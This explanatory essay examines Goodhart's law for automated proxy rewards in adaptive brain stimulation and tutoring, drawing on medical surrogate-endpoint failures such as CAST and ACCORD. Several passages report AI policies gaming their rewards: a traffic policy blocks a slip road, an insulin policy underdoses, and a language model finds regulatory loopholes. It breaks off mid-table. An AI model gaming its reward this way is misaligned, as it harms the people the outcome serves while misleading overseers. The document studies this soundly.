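# Goodhart's law when automated rewards replace human-assessed outcomes in medicine and education

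## What are a proxy reward and a human-assessed outcome?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 about the money supply, but it also applies to automated systems that treat patients and teach students. These systems adjust what they do every few seconds or minutes, while the results people want, such as easier movement or better understanding, appear late and take effort to assess. Designers therefore tune the system to a proxy reward, a substitute that a computer can calculate at every step. The result it stands in for is the human-assessed outcome, which patients or students judge for themselves or someone else measures.

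A heating controller, for example, might run while a family sleeps from eleven at night until seven in the morning. Once a minute, it reads a thermometer in the hallway and sets the radiator valves. The rule that turns readings into valve settings is its policy. The installer has programmed it to score one point for every minute the hallway stays between 17 and 19 degrees, minus a small penalty for gas use. Each minute's score is a reward, and the night's total is the return. Software that adjusts its own policy by trial and error to raise the return is doing reinforcement learning. However, the family bought the controller to sleep well, and they comment on their sleep only once, at breakfast, for the whole night.

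### A stimulator and a tutor

Parkinson's disease slows movement and often causes tremor. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and a pulse generator under the collarbone sends current through them. Unlike continuous stimulation, adaptive stimulation adjusts itself in response to a signal. The signal is commonly beta power, the strength of brain activity at roughly 13 to 35 cycles per second, which is often high in people with the disease. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes an adaptive system tested with four patients. Every two seconds, a tablet computes beta power from the implant's recordings, and the policy sets the strength of the current for the next two seconds. The reward is always a penalty: one point off if beta power is above a threshold, and up to 0.2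 points off in proportion to the current, to save the battery. A session runs for at least 300 of these steps, or ten minutes, and the patient rates it at the end. The patient's satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, makes up half of the final score. A quarter is the speed of opening and closing the hand, and a quarter is the share of the session with tremor, which a wearable motion sensor records. Although a machine also measures tremor, it belongs to the human outcome because it is a symptom patients want relieved, unlike beta power.

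Over five academic years, 1,288 students used the tutor in an introductory probability and statistics course at North Carolina State University. For each of 12 problems, the software chose whether the student would solve it alone, solve it with hints, or study the full solution. The mark for each problem, called graded correctness, was one point if the automatic grader scored the answer at least 80% correct, and zero if the answer was poorer or the software had displayed the solution. Students also took one exam before the problems and another after them. The difference between the two exam scores, adjusted for scale, is the learning gain, which the course was meant to produce.

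### One reward at every step, another only as a total

Gao and colleagues describe both systems with one piece of mathematics, a Markov decision process to which they add a second reward. The ordinary process works like this. At each step the system is in a state *s*, which for the stimulator is the beta power of the past ten steps and for the tutor a set of 140 features such as time spent on each problem. It takes an action *a*. The policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a transition rule *P* gives the probability of each state that might follow. The two rewards are:

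- the environmental reward, *r* = *R*(*s*, *a*), a fixed formula that anyone can evaluate for any state and action at any time;
- the human reward, *r*ᴴ, a random draw from a distribution that depends on the state and action. Nobody knows this distribution, and nobody sees the individual draws.

The human reward is random because the same stimulation, in the same recorded state, can suit a patient on one day and bother them on another, for reasons that no sensor picks up. What does become visible is the sum at the end of the session, the human return:

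*G*ᴴ = *r*₀ᴴ + γ*r*₁ᴴ + γ²*r*₂ᴴ + …

Here γ is a discount factor, a number below one that makes later steps count for less. The environmental return is the same sum over the environmental rewards.

A record of one stimulation session holds 300 environmental rewards and a single human return. Infinitely many sequences of 300 hidden values add up to the same total. A patient who felt fairly well throughout and one who had five bad minutes followed by relief could both give a satisfaction rating of 7, so a designer cannot tell from the rating which settings helped.

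The sum is a debatable assumption about people. If γ is 0.99, the last of 300 steps counts about a twentieth as much as the first, yet a patient who gives a rating at the end may well remember the last minutes best. The model is still useful for stating the problem, because it is hard to trace a late verdict back to particular actions whatever the exact formula.

### Why designers optimise the proxy

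Reinforcement learning tries actions and keeps those that score well, so it needs a score soon enough after each action to tell which action produced it. The tutoring course produced about 15,000 chances to award a mark, but only 1,288 learning gains. A mark also arrives in time to influence the software's next choice, while the second exam comes after the software has made all its choices.

Beta power is also easier to obtain than the human return. The tablet computes it from signals the implant already records. Gao and colleagues needed more than 100 minutes of clinical testing with a patient to determine the human return of a single stimulation policy, and patients came in monthly.

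A formula is also more consistent than people, who often give different answers to the same question. Gao and colleagues mention diabetes treatment, where satisfaction may depend on personal preference and how active the patient was that day, as well as on blood sugar. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of research on language models, say much the same about why proxies are used for those models, because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. Developers of language models can at least ask someone to pick the better of two answers, but, as Gao and colleagues point out, a patient cannot undergo the same operation several times and rank the experiences.

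In this setting, "objective" means little more than repeatable. Designers decided that an answer 80% correct deserves a point and one 79% correct deserves none. Designers also set the stimulator's threshold so that only the lowest fifth of the beta readings from early sessions would escape the penalty, and they made the penalty for one reading above it five times the penalty for two seconds of full current. These choices may be sensible, but they are human judgements made once, in advance, and the policy then trains against them without anyone asking the patient or the student again.

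### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets. They could not set inflation directly, so each picked the measure of money in circulation that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. Britain had changed its approach in 1971, and in a paper reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Goodhart calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the relationships had failed. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reference entry reposted online, he recalls that the measures the banks had chosen as targets seemed to fail worst. This prompted him to say at a conference in Sydney, in what he calls a "humorous, throwaway line", that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

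The evidence was thin, as Goodhart admits. The oil shock and a property boom and bust had disturbed all of these relationships at once. Chance could also explain part of the pattern. A bank that picks the measure that has fitted best so far will tend to pick one that fitted partly by luck, and that measure will tend to fit less well later even if no pressure is placed on it.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had reached a harsher conclusion than Goodhart about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. He argued that the more officials rely on an indicator for decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, a scheme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much pupils improved on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to particular questions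 on it. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats Campbell's and Goodhart's conclusions as independent discoveries and puts Campbell's first.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence appears in her *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from an open-research training project, links it to a point about examination performance.

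People use Goodhart's, Strathern's and Campbell's formulations almost interchangeably, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that the term "Goodhart's law" is now used so broadly that its meaning may be ambiguous. But the three claims differ. Goodhart predicts that a relationship will weaken. Strathern's claim is about whether the number still works as a measure, and it leaves out Goodhart's "tend to". Only Campbell's formulation implies that anyone ends up worse off. If a stimulator lowered beta power and the patient felt exactly as before, Goodhart and Strathern would have been right about beta power, but there would not yet be any evidence for Campbell's further claim of harm.

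### What "sociotechnical" adds

In a sociotechnical system, people and equipment produce the result together, so an engineer cannot predict it from the equipment alone. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London coined the term while studying English coal miners. NIST, the US standards agency, applies the term to AI in its risk management framework because human behaviour influences AI systems and their risks arise partly from how people use them.

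The transition rule *P* in the decision process above includes everything people do in response to the system, and the model treats *P* as fixed. That is a strong assumption for a tutor. A student who notices that only the mark counts can guess, or copy from a friend. An instructor can drill the kinds of problem that the software grades, and a department can advertise the rising scores. Each of these would change *P*, and records from earlier years would no longer describe the current course. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a version of this, in which a statistician fits a prediction rule to honest data and people later alter their own measurements because the rule is in use, even though doing so has drawbacks for them. These changes bias the predictions.

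According to Goodhart's entry, Goodhart's law differs from the Lucas critique in that institutions react as well as people. The Lucas critique is an argument in economics that people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they exercise control. Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a target want to be able to claim success, and may not act when they see someone manipulating the figure.

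In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compare regulations to reward functions because both set measurable criteria that capture only part of what their makers intended. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score well under the rules. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes without being instructed to look for them. When the simulation closed a loophole, the model found subtler ones through training. A second language model worked out the consequences of each strategy, so the experiment is better evidence about gaps in written rules than about how a real agency would respond.

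The stimulator is the less social of the two main cases because a patient's neurons can't try to produce a good reading, although clinicians and engineers choose the frequency band for each patient. The proxy can still fail in the way Goodhart described, even if nobody games it.

### Noise, omission and optimisation

People may call a signal a bad proxy because it is noisy, because it leaves something out, or because it stopped working when a system began to optimise it. These faults need different fixes, and the heating controller can have any of them.

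The hallway thermometer is noisy if it reads half a degree high one minute and half a degree low the next. Most of this error cancels out over 480 readings, and a better thermometer would reduce the rest.

The thermometer also does not detect a draughty bedroom or a rattling pipe, an omission that more readings would not fix. The tutor's mark has an omission too, because a student earns the same point for solving a problem alone as for following hints to the answer. Wang and colleagues use the term objective compression for the general case, in which a scoring rule gives the same score to many different behaviours, some much better than others.

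A proxy reward can omit part of the outcome for years without causing harm. Suppose the family's old boiler fed every radiator through one valve. The hallway and bedrooms warmed and cooled together, so the hallway reading was a decent guide to the bedrooms. The new controller has a valve for each radiator and loses reward for using gas, so it learns by trial and error to heat the hallway and shut off the bedrooms. It now earns an excellent return while the family is cold. The thermometer is still accurate, but the change in policy broke the link between hallway and bedroom temperatures. Later sections call the old single-valve routine the base policy, meaning the behaviour under which the proxy agreed with the outcome. A controller is reward hacking if it leaves the family sleeping worse than they did under that routine. Wang and colleagues call the search pressure that pushes a policy towards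 gaps between the proxy and the outcome "optimisation amplification".

Researchers often cannot tell from old records which of these faults is present. Gao and colleagues found only weak correlations between marks and learning gains in the tutoring data. They attribute this to the design of the mark, which is a fault of omission. The weak correlations do not show that optimising the mark harmed any student. To show harm, a researcher has to compare the human return under a policy trained on the proxy with the human return under a reference policy.

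## Why can optimising a correlated signal make the outcome worse?

Suppose a clinic finds that patients tend to rate a session higher when beta power was lower, or a school finds that students who get more practice problems right tend to learn more. Improving the signal will often improve the outcome a little, or at worst do nothing. But it can make the outcome worse when optimisation takes a system into situations that were rare when someone measured the correlation, or when it changes the reason the signal and the outcome went together.

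Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Several can operate at once. The regressional kind is unavoidable whenever a proxy is inexact, but it is the mildest.

### Picking the best scores from a noisy signal

A clinic might try many stimulation settings, score each by how much it lowers beta power, and keep the top 1%. A setting can score well because it suits the patient or because the reading happened to be favourable. The highest scores usually reflect both, so the clinic selects for luck as well as benefit.

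To see how much luck matters, put the proxy and the outcome on the same standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the proxy score *z*, the outcome *y* and their correlation *r*. Suppose also that they are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and a scatter plot of one against the other forms an ellipse. Then

*y* = *r*·*z* + √(1 − *r*²)·*e*

where *e* is random noise with an average of 0 that has nothing to do with *z*. Across many settings with the same score the noise averages out, so the expected outcome at score *z* is simply *r*·*z*.

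The top 1% of scores on a bell curve average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If scores have a weak positive correlation of 0.18 with outcomes, the clinic can expect an outcome 0.18 × 2.67, or about 0.48, standard deviations above average. That is less than a fifth of the gain in score, and about 31% of the chosen settings will be worse than the average setting. Choosing only the top 0.1% raises the average score to 3.37 but the expected outcome only to 0.61.

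Within the chosen 1%, the proxy hardly distinguishes one setting from another any more. All the scores are now high and close together, and the correlation drops from 0.18 to about 0.06. Strathern's version of the law has come true, yet the patients are better off on average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the word "benign" for this combination, in which the correlation among the selected cases shrinks towards zero while the goal keeps rising. They prove that it also occurs when the proxy's error is itself correlated with the goal, as long as both are normal and the goal varies more than the error. Their formula for the expected goal is, for very selective thresholds, the threshold multiplied by

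(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between the two. The top line is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. In the normal case, then, more selection lowers the goal only if the proxy and the goal were negatively correlated from the start, and nobody would have chosen such a proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat and recommends Bayesian reasoning, which here means multiplying each score by *r* before relying on it. An online critique, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this mechanism does not seem to be what the original law was about. The objection has some force, because selection moves the clinic to a higher score without changing the rule that links score to expected outcome.

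For optimisation to cause harm, the average outcome must at some point start to fall as the proxy rises, which the bell curves rule out, and optimisation must push the system past that point.

### How the relationship breaks

In extremal Goodhart, the signal tracks the outcome within the observed range but not beyond it. Among people with diabetes whose blood sugar is high, lower readings go with better health. A researcher who recorded only those people could fit a straight line and reward an insulin controller for every further drop. The controller would push blood sugar below the healthy range, where people become confused and can lose consciousness. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the fitted rule is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. In the other, the rule is right where people tested it, but a different process takes over elsewhere, as when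 wind exceeds what a gauge can register.

*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. An engineer can estimate the noise in a proxy from ordinary records, but those records may contain no sign of a sharp change that begins just outside the range they cover.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy instead of only selecting by it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two tests on which the same students tend to do well, partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores rise but a score on one test predicts less about the other, though the students need not be worse off. If a teacher simply changes the grades, students learn nothing more and the grades become useless as a measure of learning. A college that admits students with high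 grades gets students who know more, on average, but it cannot get the same result by raising its own students' grades.

The same thing can happen to a reward that a computer has learned from examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives an example in which answer length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. A model that optimises a reward based on length will then produce longer answers that are no better.

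Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings. The compilers of a rating may have chosen selectivity because good universities tended to be selective. Once universities cared about the rating, some could improve theirs by rejecting the students a good university would want. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the other party can work through any of the other mechanisms, so the label covers a lot, which is a complaint in the critique of the taxonomy. It still distinguishes the tutor, whose students can game the mark, from the stimulator.

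### A good proxy with one bad corner

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the base policy to define both a reasonable proxy and reward hacking. They wanted to exclude absurd cases, such as training a system on the exact opposite of what one wants. That makes the outcome worse, but it would be odd to call it hacking because the signal was never a proxy. They also wanted a threshold, since a mediocre policy has not necessarily hacked its reward.

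Their definitions use the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is then a weighted sum. Multiply the reward for each combination by the share of time spent there, and add up the results. Laidlaw and colleagues call the reward that designers really care about the true reward, and it plays the part of the human reward here. Their two definitions are:

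- A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, across situations and actions sampled from the base policy's occupancy measure, is a positive number *r*.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

A proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does this. The definitions do not limit how far the proxy and the true reward can differ in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. To see how much damage this permits, suppose a system has three possible states and a policy can divide its time among them in any way.

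| State | Share of time under the base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1% | 2 | −3 |

Under the base policy, the average proxy reward is 0.515 and the average true reward is 0.465. The covariance between the two rewards is about 0.196 and their standard deviations are about 0.519 and 0.607, which gives a correlation of 0.62. Most people choosing a proxy would be pleased with that correlation. The two rewards are equal in states A and B and differ only in state C, which occurs 1% of the time. Someone who checked 100 random moments would have a 37% chance of never seeing state C.

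The policy that maximises the proxy stays in C permanently. Its proxy reward is 2 and its true reward is −3, far below the base policy's 0.465. A straight line fitted to the base policy's records would have predicted a true reward of about 1.54.

Training might well look successful at first. As a policy learns to prefer A to B, its proxy reward rises from 0.515 towards 1, and the true reward rises too. The two stop rising together only when the policy discovers C. If it divides its time between A and C, its true reward falls below the base policy's once it spends more than about 13% of its time in C.

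Optimising the clinic's beta score, which had a correlation of only 0.18, gave a small improvement, while optimising this proxy, with a correlation of 0.62, causes a disaster. A correlation measured under the base policy is therefore little guide to safety unless one also knows how optimisation will change the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues define the correlation over single steps, but researchers working with patients and students can measure it only over whole sessions, which can hide a brief bad state.

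### Insulin, lockdowns and a blocked slip road

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their definitions in simulations, including one of blood-sugar control and one of a pandemic. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had already used both as examples of reward hacking.

The blood-sugar simulation extends a model of patients with type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The policy sets the insulin dose based on a simulated patient's glucose. The true reward is a standard measure of the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional feedback controller that the simulator's designers had tuned. Under this base policy, the proxy correlated with the true reward, even though a doctor would probably not choose the price of insulin as a measure of health.

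In the pandemic simulation, a disease resembling COVID-19 spreads through a model population. The policy takes test results as input and sets the level of lockdown restrictions. The true reward includes the political downsides of certain decisions, but the proxy omits them. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the base policy to imitate a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used.

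They also simulated traffic joining a motorway, where the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward depended on journey times. For each simulation, they trained a policy five times on the proxy alone and took the median true reward. These rewards are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
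|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |

The traffic policy stopped the car it controlled on the slip road and kept it there. Vehicles already on the motorway no longer had to slow down for joining traffic, so average speed rose, but the drivers stuck behind the stationary car never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so speed had looked like a sensible measure under the base policy.

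In the insulin example, the measured risk to the patient rose about eightfold. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a policy that behaves almost like the base policy at any given moment, but is somewhat more likely to give slightly less insulin because insulin costs money. Less insulin at one step means higher blood sugar at the next, and the shortfalls accumulate until typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range. Someone who compared the two policies dose by dose might not notice anything wrong, because the patient's state depends on the whole sequence of doses.

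The cause of the loss in the pandemic simulation is less obvious. If the two rewards differ only in political cost, the trained policy must have chosen restrictions whose political cost outweighed its gains on the terms included in the proxy. The result also varied considerably between training runs.

These experiments show that a policy can exploit a correlated proxy in a realistic simulation, but they don't show how often this happens. Laidlaw and colleagues took several of their test cases from earlier work on reward hacking, and they adjusted the training to make sure that hacking would appear when nothing restrained it. Skalse and colleagues give a better indication of frequency, reporting that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found reward hacking in five of the nine settings they tried. However, researchers built those nine settings to study the problem. In all of this work, the "true" reward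 is also a formula rather than a patient's report of how they feel.

### Could a proxy be impossible to hack?

If a single flaw can ruin a proxy, a designer might look for one that has none. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are any two policies where moving from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

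Their introductory example is a robot that cleans a house for an owner who cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms earns more points than another while leaving the owner worse off.

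That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic averages 1 point, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten averages 0.9. But the owner gets one clean room from the first robot and an average of 1.9 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. When policies can choose actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial ones that give every policy the same score. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the share of time it spends taking each action in each situation, so one can picture each policy as a point on a map whose coordinates are those shares. Each reward function gives the map an even slope. If the proxy's slope and the true reward's slope do not face in exactly the same direction,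 any patch of the map, however small, contains two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every situation can be reached. Rewards must depend only on the current situation and action, and the policy's choices only on the current situation. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only those that act almost without randomness, does not help, because each group still contains some policy along with all sufficiently similar ones. A finite list of policies does not have this property. For any such list in which at least two policies behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a useful unhackable proxy whose ranking of the policies differs from the true reward's. A clinic choosing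 between a few fixed stimulation programmes would be in this position, although it could then try each programme and ask the patient how well it worked.

Laidlaw and colleagues reply that this standard is far too restrictive, because a definition that accepts only a rescaled copy of the true reward cannot separate sensible proxies from foolish ones. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though a dishwashing robot would not find that policy during training. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore small disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, or weight each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it.

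The reply is persuasive about definitions, but the theorem still means that, in practice, nobody can show a proxy is safe by examining its formula alone. Its safety also depends on which policies training will reach. One response is to keep training close to the base policy, and a later section examines how well that works.

### Rare but enormous errors

Another line of research treats a proxy as the outcome plus an error and examines the size of the error. When both the outcome and the error follow bell curves, very large errors are so rare that an extremely high proxy score almost always reflects a good outcome as well as a lucky error. Some errors instead have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*, so huge errors are unusual but not astonishing.

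In a hypothetical example, a school ranks 100,000 tutoring sessions by problems solved per minute, a rate that has a correlation of 0.18 with learning. In 100 of these sessions, a faulty clock records a duration of nearly zero, which makes the rate absurdly high. Students in those sessions learned an average amount. If the school picks the top 1,000 sessions, it gets those 100 and 900 with truly high rates, and average learning is about 0.44 standard deviations above the average for all sessions. If it picks only the top 100, every session has a faulty clock, and learning is no better than average.

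Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about selecting on a signal that equals the outcome plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the outcome, then as the selection threshold rises without limit, the expected outcome returns to its average in the unselected population. If the error has a light enough tail and the outcome has no upper limit, the expected outcome grows without limit. They obtain a similar contrast for policies trained with a common penalty on departures from the base policy. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely differing from the base policy by that penalty's measure and producing no better outcomes.

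Despite the word "catastrophic", over-optimising a proxy with independent errors wastes effort but does no harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) introduced the terms "weak" Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, and "strong" Goodhart's law, where it is harmful. Harm occurs only if large errors coincide with bad outcomes.

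Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of this kind. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so it never falls below 0. The error is heavy-tailed, and large errors are more likely when the goal is small. With their scale parameter set to 1 and their shape parameter set to 4, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.65, about the same as in the example with states A, B and C. Accepting only cases with a proxy above 5 raises the average goal from 1 to about 3.5. But the average is only about 0.35 with a threshold of 12, and about 0.001 with a threshold of 20.

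Majka and El-Mhamdi also find, a little surprisingly, that in this family of examples the goal collapses faster when the error has a lighter tail. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse, because the relationship between errors and outcomes also matters.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much broader conclusion from these results. They argue that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, because a proxy for complicated human preferences leaves many things unconstrained and errors can grow in many directions. They accept that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and that nobody can measure the relevant tails when nobody can write down the true goal. Being unable to measure the tails also weakens their own case. Many unconstrained dimensions are a reason to expect large errors,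 but showing that the largest errors will fall where the outcome is worst takes a further argument, which the theorems do not provide.

The theorems give a designer even less information about a particular stimulator or tutor, because they describe what happens as the threshold goes to infinity, and a real policy stops at some finite score. The stimulator's penalty and the tutor's mark both have fixed limits, so neither proxy can produce the enormous values on which the heavy-tail argument depends. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case, but it does not prevent harm in general. In the A, B and C example, the proxy never exceeds 2, yet optimising it caused harm because the state with the highest proxy reward also had the worst outcome.

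The reassuring result about light tails also requires the errors to be independent of the true quality being measured, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. They examined two reward models, programs trained to score the answers of language models, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but it does not show whether the errors are worst where the answers are worst.

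Records from a clinic or a course would not settle the matter either. If a dangerous combination of a high proxy score and a poor outcome occurs once in a thousand sessions, the 1,288 learning gains from the probability course would contain about one example, and a researcher would probably dismiss it as an outlier. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of Kwa and colleagues' work, suggests that most metrics work only because people watch them, notice when they stop matching what matters, and correct them. For the stimulator and the tutor, people cannot make that correction until the human-assessed outcome is available.

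## What has medicine learned from measurable stand-ins that failed?

Medical researchers have long had to choose between a slow outcome and a fast measurement, though some large trials recorded both. The slow outcome, called the clinical endpoint, is how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, that researchers use in its place because they expect it to predict that outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration stresses in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), that a surrogate does not itself measure any benefit to the patient.

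Surrogates let trials enroll fewer patients and finish sooner. Suppose 4% of patients with a heart condition die within three years, and a new drug would cut that to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers need about 5,300 patients in each group and three years of follow-up. If the drug also lowers blood pressure by 5 points, and readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15, researchers have the same chance of detecting that drop with about 140 patients per group, and they can do it in weeks.

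### Suppressing extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Those with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) reports on the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested whether this prevented sudden deaths.

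The trial's design was unusually favourable to the surrogate because it compared only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could reduce. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry entry, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it reduced the extra beats. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

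The researchers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one additional death for every 21 people treated.

*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the Heart Rhythm Society's copy of the findings, reports that fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups, so these milder problems gave no warning of the extra deaths, which the researchers could not explain. They continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second phase. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an account of both phases, reports that they also ended the second phase early because too many patients had died of heart problems in their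 first two weeks on the drug and a long-term survival benefit looked unlikely.

### Driving blood sugar down

ACCORD, a trial in type 2 diabetes, is a closer parallel to an automated controller because clinicians kept adjusting treatment to bring patients' HbA1c to a target. HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. The trial enrolled 10,251 patients, who were 62 years old on average and had had diabetes for about ten years. Researchers randomly assigned them to intensive treatment, which aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7% to 7.9%. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group 7.5%.

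So the clinicians moved the surrogate. But *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, the trial's 2008 report, gives 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years. The main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, affected 352 patients in the intensive group and 371 in the standard group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

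ACCORD is weaker evidence of harm than CAST. The death rate was 22% higher with intensive treatment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 46%, so the true increase could have been tiny. A similar trial, ADVANCE, did not show more deaths, and NEJM Journal Watch called the reason for the discrepancy unclear. Patients on intensive treatment in ACCORD had more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar and gained more weight, but neither low blood sugar shortly before death nor any particular drug clearly accounted for the deaths. In both trials, lowering HbA1c this far did not significantly reduce heart attacks and strokes. ADVANCE did find less kidney disease with intensive treatment, so how well a marker works as a surrogate can depend on the outcome.

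### Surrogates that held up

Despite these failures, some surrogates work, and blood pressure is the obvious example. Trials of a wide variety of drugs have repeatedly shown that lowering blood pressure in people with hypertension reduces strokes and cardiovascular disease, and the FDA accepts a reduction in blood pressure as grounds for ordinary approval. Because these drugs work in different ways and have different side effects, a benefit that appears with nearly all of them probably comes from the lower pressure.

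*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) gives low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol as an example of a validated surrogate, since lowering it reduces the risk of cardiovascular events. People with more high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol also have fewer heart attacks, but drugs that raised it did not produce the expected benefit. Data on which patients fell ill would, on their own, have given good reason to trust both markers.

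### How a treatment can improve the marker and harm the patient

Statisticians use the term surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment nevertheless makes the outcome worse. Three arrangements of cause and effect allow it:

- **A side route.** Treatment → marker → outcome, but also treatment → outcome directly. The drug does good through the marker and more harm by another path.
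- **A hidden common cause.** Hidden condition → marker, and hidden condition → outcome. A scarred heart might produce both extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats leaves the scar where it was.
- **Different patients.** Treatment → marker in some people, and marker → outcome in others. The averages look good although the benefit never reaches anyone.

The side route is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. A hypothetical trial has 1,000 untreated and 1,000 treated patients and uses a quiet heart rhythm as its marker.

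| | Untreated patients | Deaths | Treated patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rhythm | 500 | 10 (2%) | 900 | 63 (7%) |
| Frequent extra beats | 500 | 50 (10%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 78 |

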